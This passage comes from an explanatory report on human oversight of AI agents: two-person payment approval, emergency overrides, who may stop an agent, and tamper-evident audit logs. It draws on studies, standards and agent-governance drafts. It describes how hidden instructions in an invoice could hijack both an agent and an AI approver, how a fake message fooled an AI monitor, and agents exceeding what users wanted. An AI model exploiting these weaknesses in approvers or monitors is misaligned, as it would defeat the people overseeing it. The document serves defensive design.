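The freeze has to cover values as well as names. If the approvers sign "pay invoice 1182", an agent that can edit the invoice record can change the account number afterwards. Approving a script by its file name has the same problem, because the contents can change before the script runs. Valve settings are harder, because the reactor's condition may have changed by the time two people have agreed. The approvers could instead sign a range with conditions, for example "up to 80 degrees, within the next ten minutes, while the pressure stays normal", and the valve controller could enforce it.

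The screen also has to show the approvers what they are actually signing. In February 2025, hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign its transfers. The hackers had tampered with the web page that the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved an instruction that gave the hackers control of the funds. Adding more signers who used the same page would not have helped. The approvers of an agent's payment should see the details on a screen that the agent can't alter, and preferably one of them should use a different device. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, because if the agent has accepted a forged invoice, its summary will describe the invoice as genuine to both of them.

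Signatures show that two people agreed only if each key belongs to one person. Approvers who cover for each other during holidays tend to share passwords, and then one of them can approve twice. NIST tells organisations to weigh the lack of accountability before they allow shared accounts, and it is sensible to forbid them for approvals. The agent must not be able to access either approver's account, which it could do if it can read their email and reset their passwords. The company also has to decide whether the employee who asked the agent to make the payment may be one of the two approvers. If so, only one person reviews the request independently.

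When two people must approve an action, the second may defer to the first. A junior accountant whose manager has already approved a payment is unlikely to refuse it, particularly if the manager is waiting. Choosing approvers from different reporting lines helps, as does hiding each approver's decision until both have decided.

The system should refuse any request that times out. If silence counts as approval after four hours, an agent can get a request through by submitting it at midnight, when the approvers are asleep. The system should also limit resubmission, because people give in to repeated requests. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login requests on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. An agent that retries whenever a request lapses could have the same effect without any malicious intent.

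The final check belongs in the payment service. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation should happen at each tool call, because a credential given to an agent at the start of a task doesn't show that a person authorised a particular action. If the check is in the agent's own code, a bug or an instruction hidden in a supplier's email can bypass it. The company also has to close other routes to the bank, because a stray credential like the one in the PocketOS incident would let an agent make a payment without approval.

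### Two keys without two people

Some schemes are described in the language of dual control but do not require two people. *What is AGP?*, the introductory page of BIAN's protocol, describes a "vault" with two keys. One is a signed token that shows what the agent may do and how much it may spend, and the other is a policy check against the organisation's rules. The policy engine may require a person's approval or approve the action automatically, so a payment can meet both requirements without anyone looking at it.

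The token limits what a hijacked agent can do, and the policy check applies the rules consistently at any hour, but they fail in different circumstances from two human approvers. If one administrator issues the token and also writes the policy, a single mistake by that administrator can get an action past both checks. Neither check will detect that a payment within the limit, to an approved supplier, is for goods that never arrived. A company that tells its auditor it has "dual control" should say whether it means two people or a token and a policy check.

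### The EU's two-person check

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

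The Act's requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national lawmakers have judged it disproportionate. A false match in these fields may lead to arrest or deportation, and many of the system's users probably work in them. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself case by case, but a national parliament could exempt every force in the country.

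A non-binding recital in the EU AI Act makes the check lighter still. Under it, the two people may come from one organisation or several and may include the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. Such a log proves that two accounts clicked "confirm", but not that either person compared the faces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more broadly that the usual compliance tests work for things like documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy, but cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective.

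The most important word in Article 14(5) is "separately". If courts read it to mean that the second person must decide without seeing the first person's answer, the provision will be stricter than most company approval systems.

### How much a second person adds

If each approver misses one bad request in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad request one time in 10,000. In practice, their mistakes are usually related. Both may read the same misleading summary or be rushed on the same busy afternoon, and one may trust the other to have checked properly.

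Nuclear engineers have a standard way to account for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann and estimates the chance that people will fail in a sequence of tasks at a power plant. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out its five levels of dependence. In the formulas, k is the chance that the second person fails when nothing links the two tasks. The table's last two columns apply the formulas to two approvers who each miss 1 per cent.

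| Dependence | Chance that the second misses, if the first did | With k = 1% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

A company that assumed its two approvers made errors independently would expect one bad payment in 10,000 to get through. Under moderate dependence, about one in 660 would, and under high dependence the second approver would catch only half of the bad payments the first missed.

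All five formulas are versions of one, in which a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1:

**chance that the second misses, if the first did = a + (1 − a) × k**

The second approver's own skill matters little once a is larger than k. Under moderate dependence, training that halves only the second approver's miss rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5, would reduce the cases that both miss from 0.151 per cent to 0.147. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, with no extra training, would bring them down to 0.06 per cent. So it is usually better to spend money on separate evidence, screens and managers than on a more expert second approver.

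The exact levels deserve little trust. Yang and Park point out that the weights of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent had no documented basis, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, using:

**a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))**

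w is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed, and m is the number in which both actions failed. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Even the lowest is above THERP's "moderate" level of dependence. At that lowest estimate, if each approver alone misses 1 per cent of cases, both would miss about 0.21 per cent.

These estimates rest on very few failures, however. The 20 per cent comes from five trials in which the earlier action failed, and the later action also failed in only one of them. One more joint failure would have doubled the estimate. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and the estimate for a pair with none would have been zero. Each pair also consisted of consecutive actions in the same trial, not one person checking another's decision, so the two actions probably share more causes of error than two approvers'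 decisions would. The paper describes its analysis as preliminary. It is good evidence that one fixed weight does not suit every pair of tasks, but weak evidence about what the weight should be for payments.

Yang and Park found that dependence fell by about 26 percentage points when the two actions took place in different areas of the control display, although their model explains only about a third of the variation. That fits the advice to give approvers separate screens. In 2021, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff published a newer model in which analysts assess how the failure of the first action changes the conditions for the next one, instead of choosing from five levels of dependence. For approvers, that means assessing what the second person knows and feels after the first has said yes.

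### What happened when researchers added a second person

Aviation researchers tested pairs of people working with an automated aid for automation bias, the habit of relying on the machine instead of looking for information oneself. Two people reviewing an AI agent's request are in a similar position. Automation bias produces omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the machine despite contradictory evidence.

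In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make omission errors and commission errors. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An approver who follows an agent's bad recommendation makes a commission error, so training might help with that. It seems less likely to help approvers notice what the agent left out of the request.

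Mosier and colleagues then repeated the test with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). The bias persisted in crews, and this time neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the machine's information made a difference. Pilots' performance on an earlier flight without these measures predicted their results better. This makes it less likely that a warning next to the "approve" button will make people careful.

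The omission errors were due in part to the decision aid itself, not to general carelessness. A related experiment, *Automation*, compared people who had an aid with people who did the same tasks without one. In a 1999 paper on the same comparison, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that it failed to flag, while people with it responded to 59 per cent. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly, so removing it would worsen performance on those events.

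In all these crew studies, the two people worked together, but an approval system can keep them apart. Evidence from hospitals suggests that this matters. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

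For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital and record 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared them with the medical records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1 per cent, got an independent check, while 92.5 per cent got what Westbrook and colleagues call a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated.

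Where the hospital required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Where nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds were 29 per cent lower, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they choose to do, or they may ask for one when they have time and already feel careful. An observational study can't separate these explanations. Only 36 of the checks were independent, which shows how rarely a written rule leads to independent checking and leaves almost no evidence on whether it works.

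The best reason to keep a second person comes from a randomised trial. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) describes a simulated emergency with two planted errors. When the vial held the wrong drug, 54 per cent of nurses checking alone noticed, against 100 per cent with a double check. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, which takes arithmetic to find, 9 per cent noticed alone and 33 per cent with a double check. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that two people catch obvious errors far more dependably than subtle ones. An approval screen can make subtle errors easier to spot by doing the calculation or lookup for the approvers, for instance by printing "this account has never received a payment" beside the amount.

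### Approval fatigue

Hospital nurses check a few drugs for each patient, but people who supervise AI agents may face dozens of requests an hour, and the available data suggest that they approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions of experience.

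A careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people stopped reading. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but not for payments, where stepping in after the transfer is too late. The figures come from a company studying its own product and cover single users, not pairs.

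How well a two-person rule works depends on how many bad requests people approve, and a company can measure this by planting some. Airports do something similar when their scanners add an image of a fake weapon to a real bag. The company could slip in payment requests with a wrong account number or a duplicate invoice, with the payment service set to refuse them whatever the approvers decide. Suppose the first approver misses 20 of 200 planted requests, the second misses 8 of those 20, and the second misses 5 per cent when judging alone. Yang and Park's formula then gives (8 − 1) / (20 × 0.95), a dependence of about 37 per cent. This estimate is more useful than a level picked from the THERP table because it is based on the company's own staff, and the company could repeat the test after changing the screens or the pairs.

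A company can also control how many actions need two approvers. If 300 payments a day each needed two people for five minutes, the checks would take 50 hours of staff time a day, and nobody would do them properly. Checking only the three largest would take half an hour. A second approver also increases the number of good payments refused by mistake. If each approver wrongly refuses 2 per cent and they judge independently, nearly 4 per cent of good payments will be refused, and colleagues will press the approvers to be less strict. Both problems are reasons to use the rule on very few actions and cover the rest with spending limits.

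### Can an AI model be the second approver?

A second AI model would be cheap, available at all hours and able to read every line of a contract. It would not satisfy the existing rules, because NIST requires two authorised individuals and the EU AI Act requires two natural persons. A company could still adopt it under its own policy, and the benefit would depend on whether it catches what the human approver misses.

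In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate AI classifier decides whether Claude Code's riskier actions may go ahead. When Anthropic tested it, the classifier missed about 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked about 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If a human approver misses 1 per cent of bad actions and the classifier's misses are independent of the human's, the two together would miss 0.17 per cent. That is about the same as two such human approvers with moderate dependence, so a less accurate but independent checker can help as much as a skilled one who tends to follow the first.

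That independence is hard to get. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. The study used test questions rather than payment requests, and agreeing on a wrong answer isn't the same as missing the same fraud. Still, a company shouldn't assume that buying its approver from a different supplier makes the errors independent.

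An attacker can also target both models at once. A sentence hidden in an invoice that gets the agent to pay may also get the AI approver to approve the payment, because both read the invoice. In the research system that Zabolotnii describes, a single fake message made an AI monitor rate harmful actions as much less risky. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. For payments, the AI approver could see only the frozen details and the company's own records. This would make the approver hard to fool with words, but it couldn't notice anything odd in the invoice.

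An AI checker helps most when both people stay in place and the AI has a veto. It reads every request first and can refuse one or mark a detail for the approvers, but its agreement never counts as a signature. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of requests, an agent that makes 300 payments a day will have about one good payment held up daily, which someone can release. The approvers may relax because the AI has already checked the request, as the crews did with their automated aids. Showing them the AI's comments only after they have voted would avoid most of that risk, and they could still change their vote to a refusal before the payment goes out.

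## Emergency override: who may set a safeguard aside, and how

In the running example, the plant has to pay 30,000 dollars for emergency coolant at 3 a.m. The company requires two approvals for payments above 10,000 dollars, and the night manager can't reach the second approver. If she has no official way to pay, she may well find an unofficial one, such as using a colleague's password. An emergency override lets her set the two-person rule aside openly, for one purpose and a short time. When a rule controls who may see or use something, overriding it is called break-glass access, after the pane in front of a fire alarm.

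A company can handle the emergencies it foresees with ordinary rules instead of an override. For example, it could let the night manager alone approve coolant purchases from two named suppliers whenever the tank's own gauge reads below a quarter, and the payment service can check that rule like any other. An override is for emergencies nobody foresaw, so the company has to give someone power without knowing how they will use it. A sound procedure limits that power in seven steps.

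| Step | In the coolant case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the emergency | The night manager writes down the supplier, the amount and why the payment can't wait | Use for convenience, and reasons too vague to check later |
| Prove identity | She signs in with her own account and a hardware key | Someone else, or the agent, acting in her name |
| Grant a narrow power | The payment service accepts her approval alone for one payment of up to 30,000 dollars to that supplier | One emergency opening the whole bank account |
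| Alert others | The second approver and the security desk get a message at once | Secret use, and objections that come too late |
| Record everything | A log that she can't edit keeps the request, the grant and the payment | Later disputes about who did what |
| End it automatically | The power lapses after one payment or 30 minutes | An override that everybody forgets to remove |
| Review it | Within two days, someone she doesn't report to checks the reason and the delivery | Repeated misuse, and a bad rule that nobody corrects |

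The alert and the first log entry should come before the override takes effect. Otherwise, a thief who has taken over the manager's account gets the payment before anyone hears about it.

The override also has to work when other systems don't. For example, an override that depends on the company's login service is useless when that service is down. Many companies therefore keep a separate emergency account, lock its password in a safe and change the password after each use.

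Automatic expiry can do harm if the emergency lasts longer than the override. The manager should be able to renew the override by giving a fresh reason each time. After a few hours, the company should be able to find a second person to agree.

Fraudsters know that people relax rules in an emergency, and a false email saying that the coolant is about to run out may look as urgent as a true one. The manager should read the tank's gauge rather than rely on the agent's summary before she declares an emergency, and the override should apply only to suppliers the company has paid before.

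### How hospitals, plants and railways do it

NIST's *SP 800-53*, the US catalogue of security controls that defines dual authorisation, also includes a control for audited overrides of automated access controls, AC-3(10). An organisation that adopts it specifies the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. NIST suggests threats to human life or to critical missions as conditions. The control sets no time limit and requires no alert, so the organisation has to add those itself. Older guidance, which Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement* reproduces, asked organisations only to consider an override and described it as "controlled, audited, and manual". The word "manual" is worth keeping for AI agents because it rules out software that grants itself an exception.

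The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic patient information during an emergency (Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical safeguards*, 2009). The current text in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* still marks this procedure as required. By contrast, the 2009 edition marks automatic logoff as "addressable", which lets a hospital choose a reasonable alternative. The emergency clause lets each hospital decide who may use the procedure and for how long.

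In health care, break-glass access usually requires the clinician to give a justification, the system to log the access automatically, and someone to review it afterwards, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 proposal for a medical card that patients carry. The proposed card has a code that a clinician can scan, and a "Break Glass" option for when the patient is unconscious and can't consent. Break-glass access protects patients' lives well, but their privacy depends mostly on the review, because the clinician has already read the record by then.

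Chemical plants bypass safety functions mostly for planned work, such as testing a sensor, and their rules, unlike the hospital version, require measures to compensate for the lost protection. Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that these measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. *Triconex Safety View*, a Schneider Electric brochure for software that manages bypasses, reproduces the clause. Operators must also know the maximum time allowed in bypass and what to do before they lift the bypass. If technicians take a tank's high-level switch out of service, an operator might read the level by hand every 15 minutes. For the coolant payment, a compensating measure could be to call the supplier, on a number already in the company's files, and confirm the bank account.

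The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, advises caution before anyone authorises a bypass while the plant is unstable. Its *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* also recommends re-evaluating permits that run for many hours, because plant conditions may have changed and the compensating measures may no longer work. Operators are most likely to ask for a bypass when the plant is unstable, so whoever grants it should know the process well enough to refuse.

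In August 2008, workers at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, restarted a unit that broke down pesticide residue in a heated tank. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, operators had bypassed interlocks that should have kept the residue out until the tank held enough solvent at the right temperature. A runaway reaction burst the tank and killed two workers. Operators had done the same at earlier start-ups because the heater had difficulty reaching the required temperature. A time limit on each bypass would have helped little, since they would have needed a new one at every start-up. A reviewer who asked why they kept needing bypasses might have got the heater replaced.

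Railways have one of the most tightly limited overrides. The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives each train a point that it may not pass and stops the train automatically if it does. When signalling equipment fails, a train might wait at that point for hours with a clear line ahead. The signaller can then give the driver a written order to proceed, and the driver selects an override in the cab. Under the default settings, which national railways may change, the override is available only while the train is standing still. It limits the train to 30 km/h and lapses after 60 seconds or 200 metres, or once the train has passed the point. The train then continues in a mode limited to 40 km/h, and its recorder logs the driver's action.

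The ETCS override removes the automatic stop but lowers the speed limit. The signaller's order comes from outside the train's equipment, so the limits on speed, time and distance still protect passengers if a driver uses the override without permission. A payment service could likewise drop the second signature for the coolant purchase and cut the agent's own limit to zero until someone reviews the override.

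### When the exception becomes routine

The review at the end works only if people rarely use the override. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system in central Norway, where staff could open records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. In one month, staff opened about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records this way. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this use was too frequent and widespread to count as an exception. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons were stock phrases of no use to an auditor.

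Fifty-four per cent of 99,352 is about 53,650 records. If a reviewer spent five minutes on one access to each, the review would take about 4,470 hours, or a month's work for some 30 full-time staff. Checking a sample doesn't help much. The chance that a sample contains at least one case of misuse is:

**1 − (1 − f)^m**

Here f is the share of overrides that reviewers check and m is the number of misuses. Suppose ten of the 53,650 accesses were snooping. A reviewer who checked 2 per cent would spend about 90 hours and have an 18 per cent chance of coming across at least one of the ten. The reviewer would also have to recognise it, which would be difficult because the snooper probably picked the same stock reason as everyone else. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, similarly concluded from a simulation that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital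 and that checking even a few per cent was a very large job.

*Access control*, a fact sheet for Norway's health sector, requires staff to document why they granted themselves access. It also requires the organisation to follow up each incident as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the rules that someone has to deal with. A hospital could do that for twenty incidents a month but not for tens of thousands.

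The normal permissions didn't fit the work, so better reviewers would not have solved the problem. Patients move between departments, and people whom nobody listed in advance treat them. Røstad and Edsberg proposed using the informative reasons in the log to learn what access the staff routinely needed, so that the hospital could grant it without an exception. The thesis suggests tying access to decisions about a patient's treatment instead of to job titles, and predicts that this would save staff considerable time. Changes like these might leave few enough overrides for someone to read.

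These figures are twenty years old and come from one region, but later work still relies on them. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a 2021 review and simulation study, cites Norwegian research in which roughly 45 per cent of users opened about half of 100,000 records this way. The figures show how common an override can become when it is easy to use, but they are weak evidence of how often hospitals use break-glass access today, and even weaker evidence for companies that run AI agents.

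A company can base its limit on overrides on the time it has to review them. If a manager has ten hours a month for reviews and each takes half an hour, the limit is 20 a month. If staff use the override 60 times a month, the company should change the rule they keep setting aside, perhaps by raising the two-person threshold for suppliers it has paid for years.

Some designers leave out the override. BIAN advertises "No bypass path" for its agent protocol, which requires both a token and a policy check before an action. This removes the kind of override that the Norwegian staff used too often. But the coolant payment still has to go through, so a company using the protocol would have to write its emergency rules into the policy beforehand. If it left one out, its staff would have only unofficial methods, such as an administrator loosening the policy for every agent at once.

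### ACGP's emergency procedure

The most detailed override procedure in ACGP (2026) is in ACGP-1007, a draft security specification last updated on 8 January. The draft uses "override" to mean overruling the agent, so the procedure is a way to stop an agent. Someone reports an incident and its severity. For agents in the lower three tiers, one administrator must approve. For the upper three, an administrator and a security officer must both approve, and the draft's sample code waits up to 300 seconds for them. If either approval is missing by then, the code returns an error and takes no action against the agent.

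Once it has the approvals, the code halts the agent, isolates it, revokes its credentials and shuts down the agents it started, if the incident is critical. It then writes a record and notifies the head of security, the governance administrator and the engineer on call. The company has 72 hours to write an incident report. The example agent scored 10, which puts it in the fourth of six tiers, so under this draft nobody could stop it alone.

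Several details would cause trouble in an emergency:

- The code writes its record and notifies people only after the approvals arrive. Unless the approval step raises its own alarm, a request that times out leaves the agent running and nobody else aware of it.
- The draft requires overrides within five minutes for critical incidents, but the approvals alone may take all five.
- In the sample access rules, operators may view agents and acknowledge alerts but not suspend an agent. Governance administrators may suspend one, but only during business hours. At 3 a.m. that leaves the "super admin".
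- No role in those rules is called "security", so a company would have to decide for itself who the second approver is.

The January draft also lets software stop an agent without approval. If the monitor detects an attempt to escape, it halts the agent immediately, whereas an engineer who saw the same evidence would have to find a colleague first. This makes some sense, because a monitor that follows fixed conditions won't halt an agent out of a grudge against the employer, as an engineer might. But the monitor will miss whatever its designers didn't anticipate, and then only the engineer can react.

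ACGP's authoritative specifications are now ACGP-1 to ACGP-7, which do not include the draft ACGP-1007. ACGP's newer *Tripwires & Safety Semantics* (7 March 2026) requires "authorized operator credentials" for the kill switch and does not mention a second person. The switch takes priority over any evaluation in progress and blocks further actions until someone clears it. ACGP recommends, but does not require, that two people approve before a halted agent in the top tier, GT-5, resumes. Every emergency action must leave a record of the operator, the justification, the time, the action and the agent's state.

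The sample code in ACGP's implementation guide enables dual control for the kill switch itself, which conflicts with the March text. Under ACGP's rules, when its specifications overlap, the one responsible for the topic prevails, and the March document is responsible for halts. A developer should probably follow the March document and use the guide's dual control for restarts.

These documents describe emergency powers only for stopping an agent, so none of them helps the night manager pay for coolant. ACGP's Safety-Critical profile asks for emergency override procedures without defining them, and ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls* (2026) tells each company to define and document its own rules for operator overrides. ACGP's ways of loosening control don't suit her either, because switching to passive mode turns every refusal into advice, and weakening a policy under the Safety-Critical profile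 takes at least a day.

### One person or two to stop an agent

Waiting for a second approver gives an agent more time to act before a stop takes hold. In the earlier example, 200 misdirected payments went out when one operator took 10 seconds to decide. If the decision takes the full 300 seconds that ACGP's January draft allows and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 5 × (20 + 300 + 2) + 40 = 1,650 payments.

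| Who has to agree to the stop | Payments completed |
|---|---|
| One operator, who decides in 10 seconds | 200 |
| Two approvers, who take 60 seconds | 450 |
| Two approvers, who take 300 seconds | 1,650 |
| Two approvers, whose first request times out and whose second takes 300 seconds | 3,150 |

At 1,000 dollars a payment, the step from 200 to 1,650 costs 1.45 million dollars.

Requiring two people may also prevent the stop altogether. Suppose two people are on call, each with a 90 per cent chance of responding within five minutes, independently of the other. If either can stop the agent, the stop succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If both must agree, it succeeds 81 per cent of the time, so it fails in nearly one emergency in five. Having two people on call for each of the two roles raises the success rate to 98 per cent, but the company then needs four people on call. The responses may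 also not be independent, because an incident that floods the network could cut off everyone at once.

The case for requiring two people is that a wrong stop can do harm. A dismissed employee or a thief with one stolen password could shut down the agent that schedules a hospital's operating theatres, and an honest operator could do the same after misreading an alarm. A second person would catch some of these mistakes and abuses. The company could also answer the concern that one individual holds too much power over a system many people depend on.

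The harm from a wrong stop depends mostly on how quickly someone can undo it. In November 2017, a departing Twitter worker deactivated President Trump's account, and the company restored it 11 minutes later. In January 2018, one employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It then began requiring two people for such alerts. A stopped agent can usually be restarted, unlike an alert that people have already read, which can't be recalled.

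The company can compare the two risks with rough numbers. Suppose a fast payment fault happens once in ten years and a five-minute delay in stopping it adds 1.45 million dollars in losses, or 145,000 dollars a year on average. If a wrong stop costs 2,000 dollars in late fees and staff time, the second approver would have to prevent more than 72 wrong stops a year to be worth the delay. That is more than one a week, which no sensible company would tolerate from an operator.

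The harm done by waiting for a second person to approve a stop depends on the other limits on the agent. At its normal pace of about 300 payments a day, the agent makes one roughly every five minutes, so about one more payment goes out during the wait. If the payment service also enforces a cap of 5,000 dollars a day, the faulty agent hits the cap within a second or so, and waiting adds almost no further loss. Requiring two people to stop an agent is therefore least harmful when the agent can't do much damage quickly, and it would be a poor choice for the fast, powerful agents that ACGP's January draft applied it to.

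For the reactor, making the stop transfer control of the valves to the fixed controller is better than requiring two signatures, because one person can then use the stop safely. If stopping the agent leaves the reactor without cooling, a wrong stop could cause a runaway reaction, and a second signature only makes that accident less frequent.

### Testing an asymmetric rule

These arguments favour an asymmetric rule: one authorised person may stop the agent, but two must agree to restart it or to disable a safeguard. ACGP's March text comes close to this rule for GT-5. The rule also matches older practice, in which anyone can hit a factory's emergency stop and either pilot can disconnect the autopilot. It works well for the payment fault because the operator can stop the agent alone while money is leaving, and the restart can wait for a colleague.

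A hostile insider can exploit one person's power to stop the agent, though. If a company also makes every restart wait a day, one operator who presses the button daily can keep the agent off indefinitely. The company can weaken this attack by making the first stop provisional. The agent stays off for, say, four hours, during which two others either confirm the stop or lift it at once. If nobody responds in that time, the agent stays off. An operator whose stops the others lift twice in a month would lose the power to stop the agent until someone has talked to them. GAP, a draft agent protocol on the IETF website, similarly lists several forms of revocation, including an immediate one, a "provisional block" and one that needs a quorum.

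The rule is also ambiguous when the agent is itself a safeguard. Suppose the company runs a second agent that screens payments for fraud. One person may stop an agent, but stopping this one disables a protection, which takes two people. If one person were enough, a thief with a single operator's password could turn off the screening. The company can resolve this by making the payment system automatically hold all payments while the screening agent is stopped. One person can then safely stop the agent, and resuming payments without it would count as disabling a safeguard.

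A strict two-person rule would leave the night manager unable to set a safeguard aside when she is alone. The seven-step override lets her do so, within narrow limits that make up for the missing signature. The second approver gets the alert and can cancel the payment during the ten minutes the bank holds it. No override should let her take a larger or irreversible action alone, such as disabling the reactor's high-temperature trip. She should shut the reactor down instead, which she is allowed to do without asking anyone.

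The rules for a stop should also reflect how much it shuts down. An operator who can switch off every agent in a hospital group, or a model that thousands of companies rely on, has far more power than one who can pause a single payment agent, and a mistake would take much longer to undo. A company could let one person stop any single agent, or all the agents on one task, and require a second person for anything wider. In a fast incident that spreads across the whole fleet, a second signature would delay the response, so the on-call operator should be able to stop the worst-affected group immediately while a colleague reads the evidence for stopping the rest.

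## The audit trail: what must be recorded and how tampering is detected

The night manager alone approves the coolant payment, so the review two days later is the main check on it. The reviewer wasn't there at 3 a.m. and has to work out from the record what the manager knew, what authority she had and how she used it. The record needs to cover all three, and the reviewer needs some proof that nobody has changed it since.

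### What one record has to contain

A record of the coolant override could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What it lets the reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Night manager, staff number 2207, signed in with her own hardware key | Who made the decision |
| Authority | Emergency override E-17: one payment of up to 30,000 dollars to one supplier, until 03:42 | Whether she stayed within her power |
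| Exact action | Pay 30,000 dollars to the account ending 4471 | Whether the bank made the same payment |
| Inputs shown | Tank gauge at 19 per cent; account last paid in August; two unanswered calls to the second approver | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |
| Reason | "Tank empty by 06:00, delivery possible by 05:30" | Whether it was a real emergency |
| Time | Requested 03:09:41, granted 03:12:05, sent 03:12:30 | The order of events |
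| Versions | Payment service 4.2, payment rules 31, the agent's model version | Whether a change to the software or rules played a part |
| Outcome | Bank released the payment at 03:22:30; coolant arrived at 05:40 | Whether it worked |

The outcome is recorded after the other fields, so in practice the system writes several entries under one reference number. A dual approval needs the same fields, with a separate actor, set of inputs, time and signature for each approver, all tied to the same frozen action. The separate times can show that the approvers didn't read the invoice, for example if both approved a 400,000-dollar payment within four seconds of opening it.

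Companies can easily leave the inputs out of the record because they already store them elsewhere. But those values change, and a reviewer who checks a tank's gauge two days later may find that the tank has been refilled. ACGP's *Messages & Wire Protocol* (2026) defines a record of a human decision that contains the reviewer's identifier, the outcome, a justification, the time, and the IDs of the request and the agent's action. Each record holds one reviewer, so a dual approval would need two records. ACGP sends the reviewer the agent's original action and the steward's evaluation, but it lets each company design the screen, so nobody can tell afterwards what the reviewer saw. The model version is optional in the agent's own record.

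Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the toolkit described earlier, includes software that reconstructs the circumstances of a past decision from several logs. By default it collects events from within five seconds of the decision, so it could miss an approval given two minutes earlier. It rates the completeness of a reconstruction by how many of five items are present: the agent's identity, its trust score, the policy rules, the type of action and the outcome. A reconstruction can therefore be rated complete without naming the person who approved the action.

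The "actor" field is only as reliable as the company's login system. ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls* (2026) requires a second login factor for administrators but not for the operators who review the steward's interventions, and ACGP's *Known Limitations* leaves identity checks to whoever installs the protocol. If operators share a password, the record may name the wrong one.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

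The fingerprint that the approvers of a payment sign comes from a hash function, written H, which can also protect a log. With SHA-256, the function that both ACGP and Microsoft use, the fingerprint, or hash, is 256 bits long, and nobody has ever found two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))**

Here r(i) is the i-th record and h(i) is its hash. For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 41, add the payment in thousands of dollars, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 1 and the payments are 12, 30 and 8.

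| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 41 × 1 + 12 = 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 30 | 41 × 53 + 30 = 2,203 | 69 |
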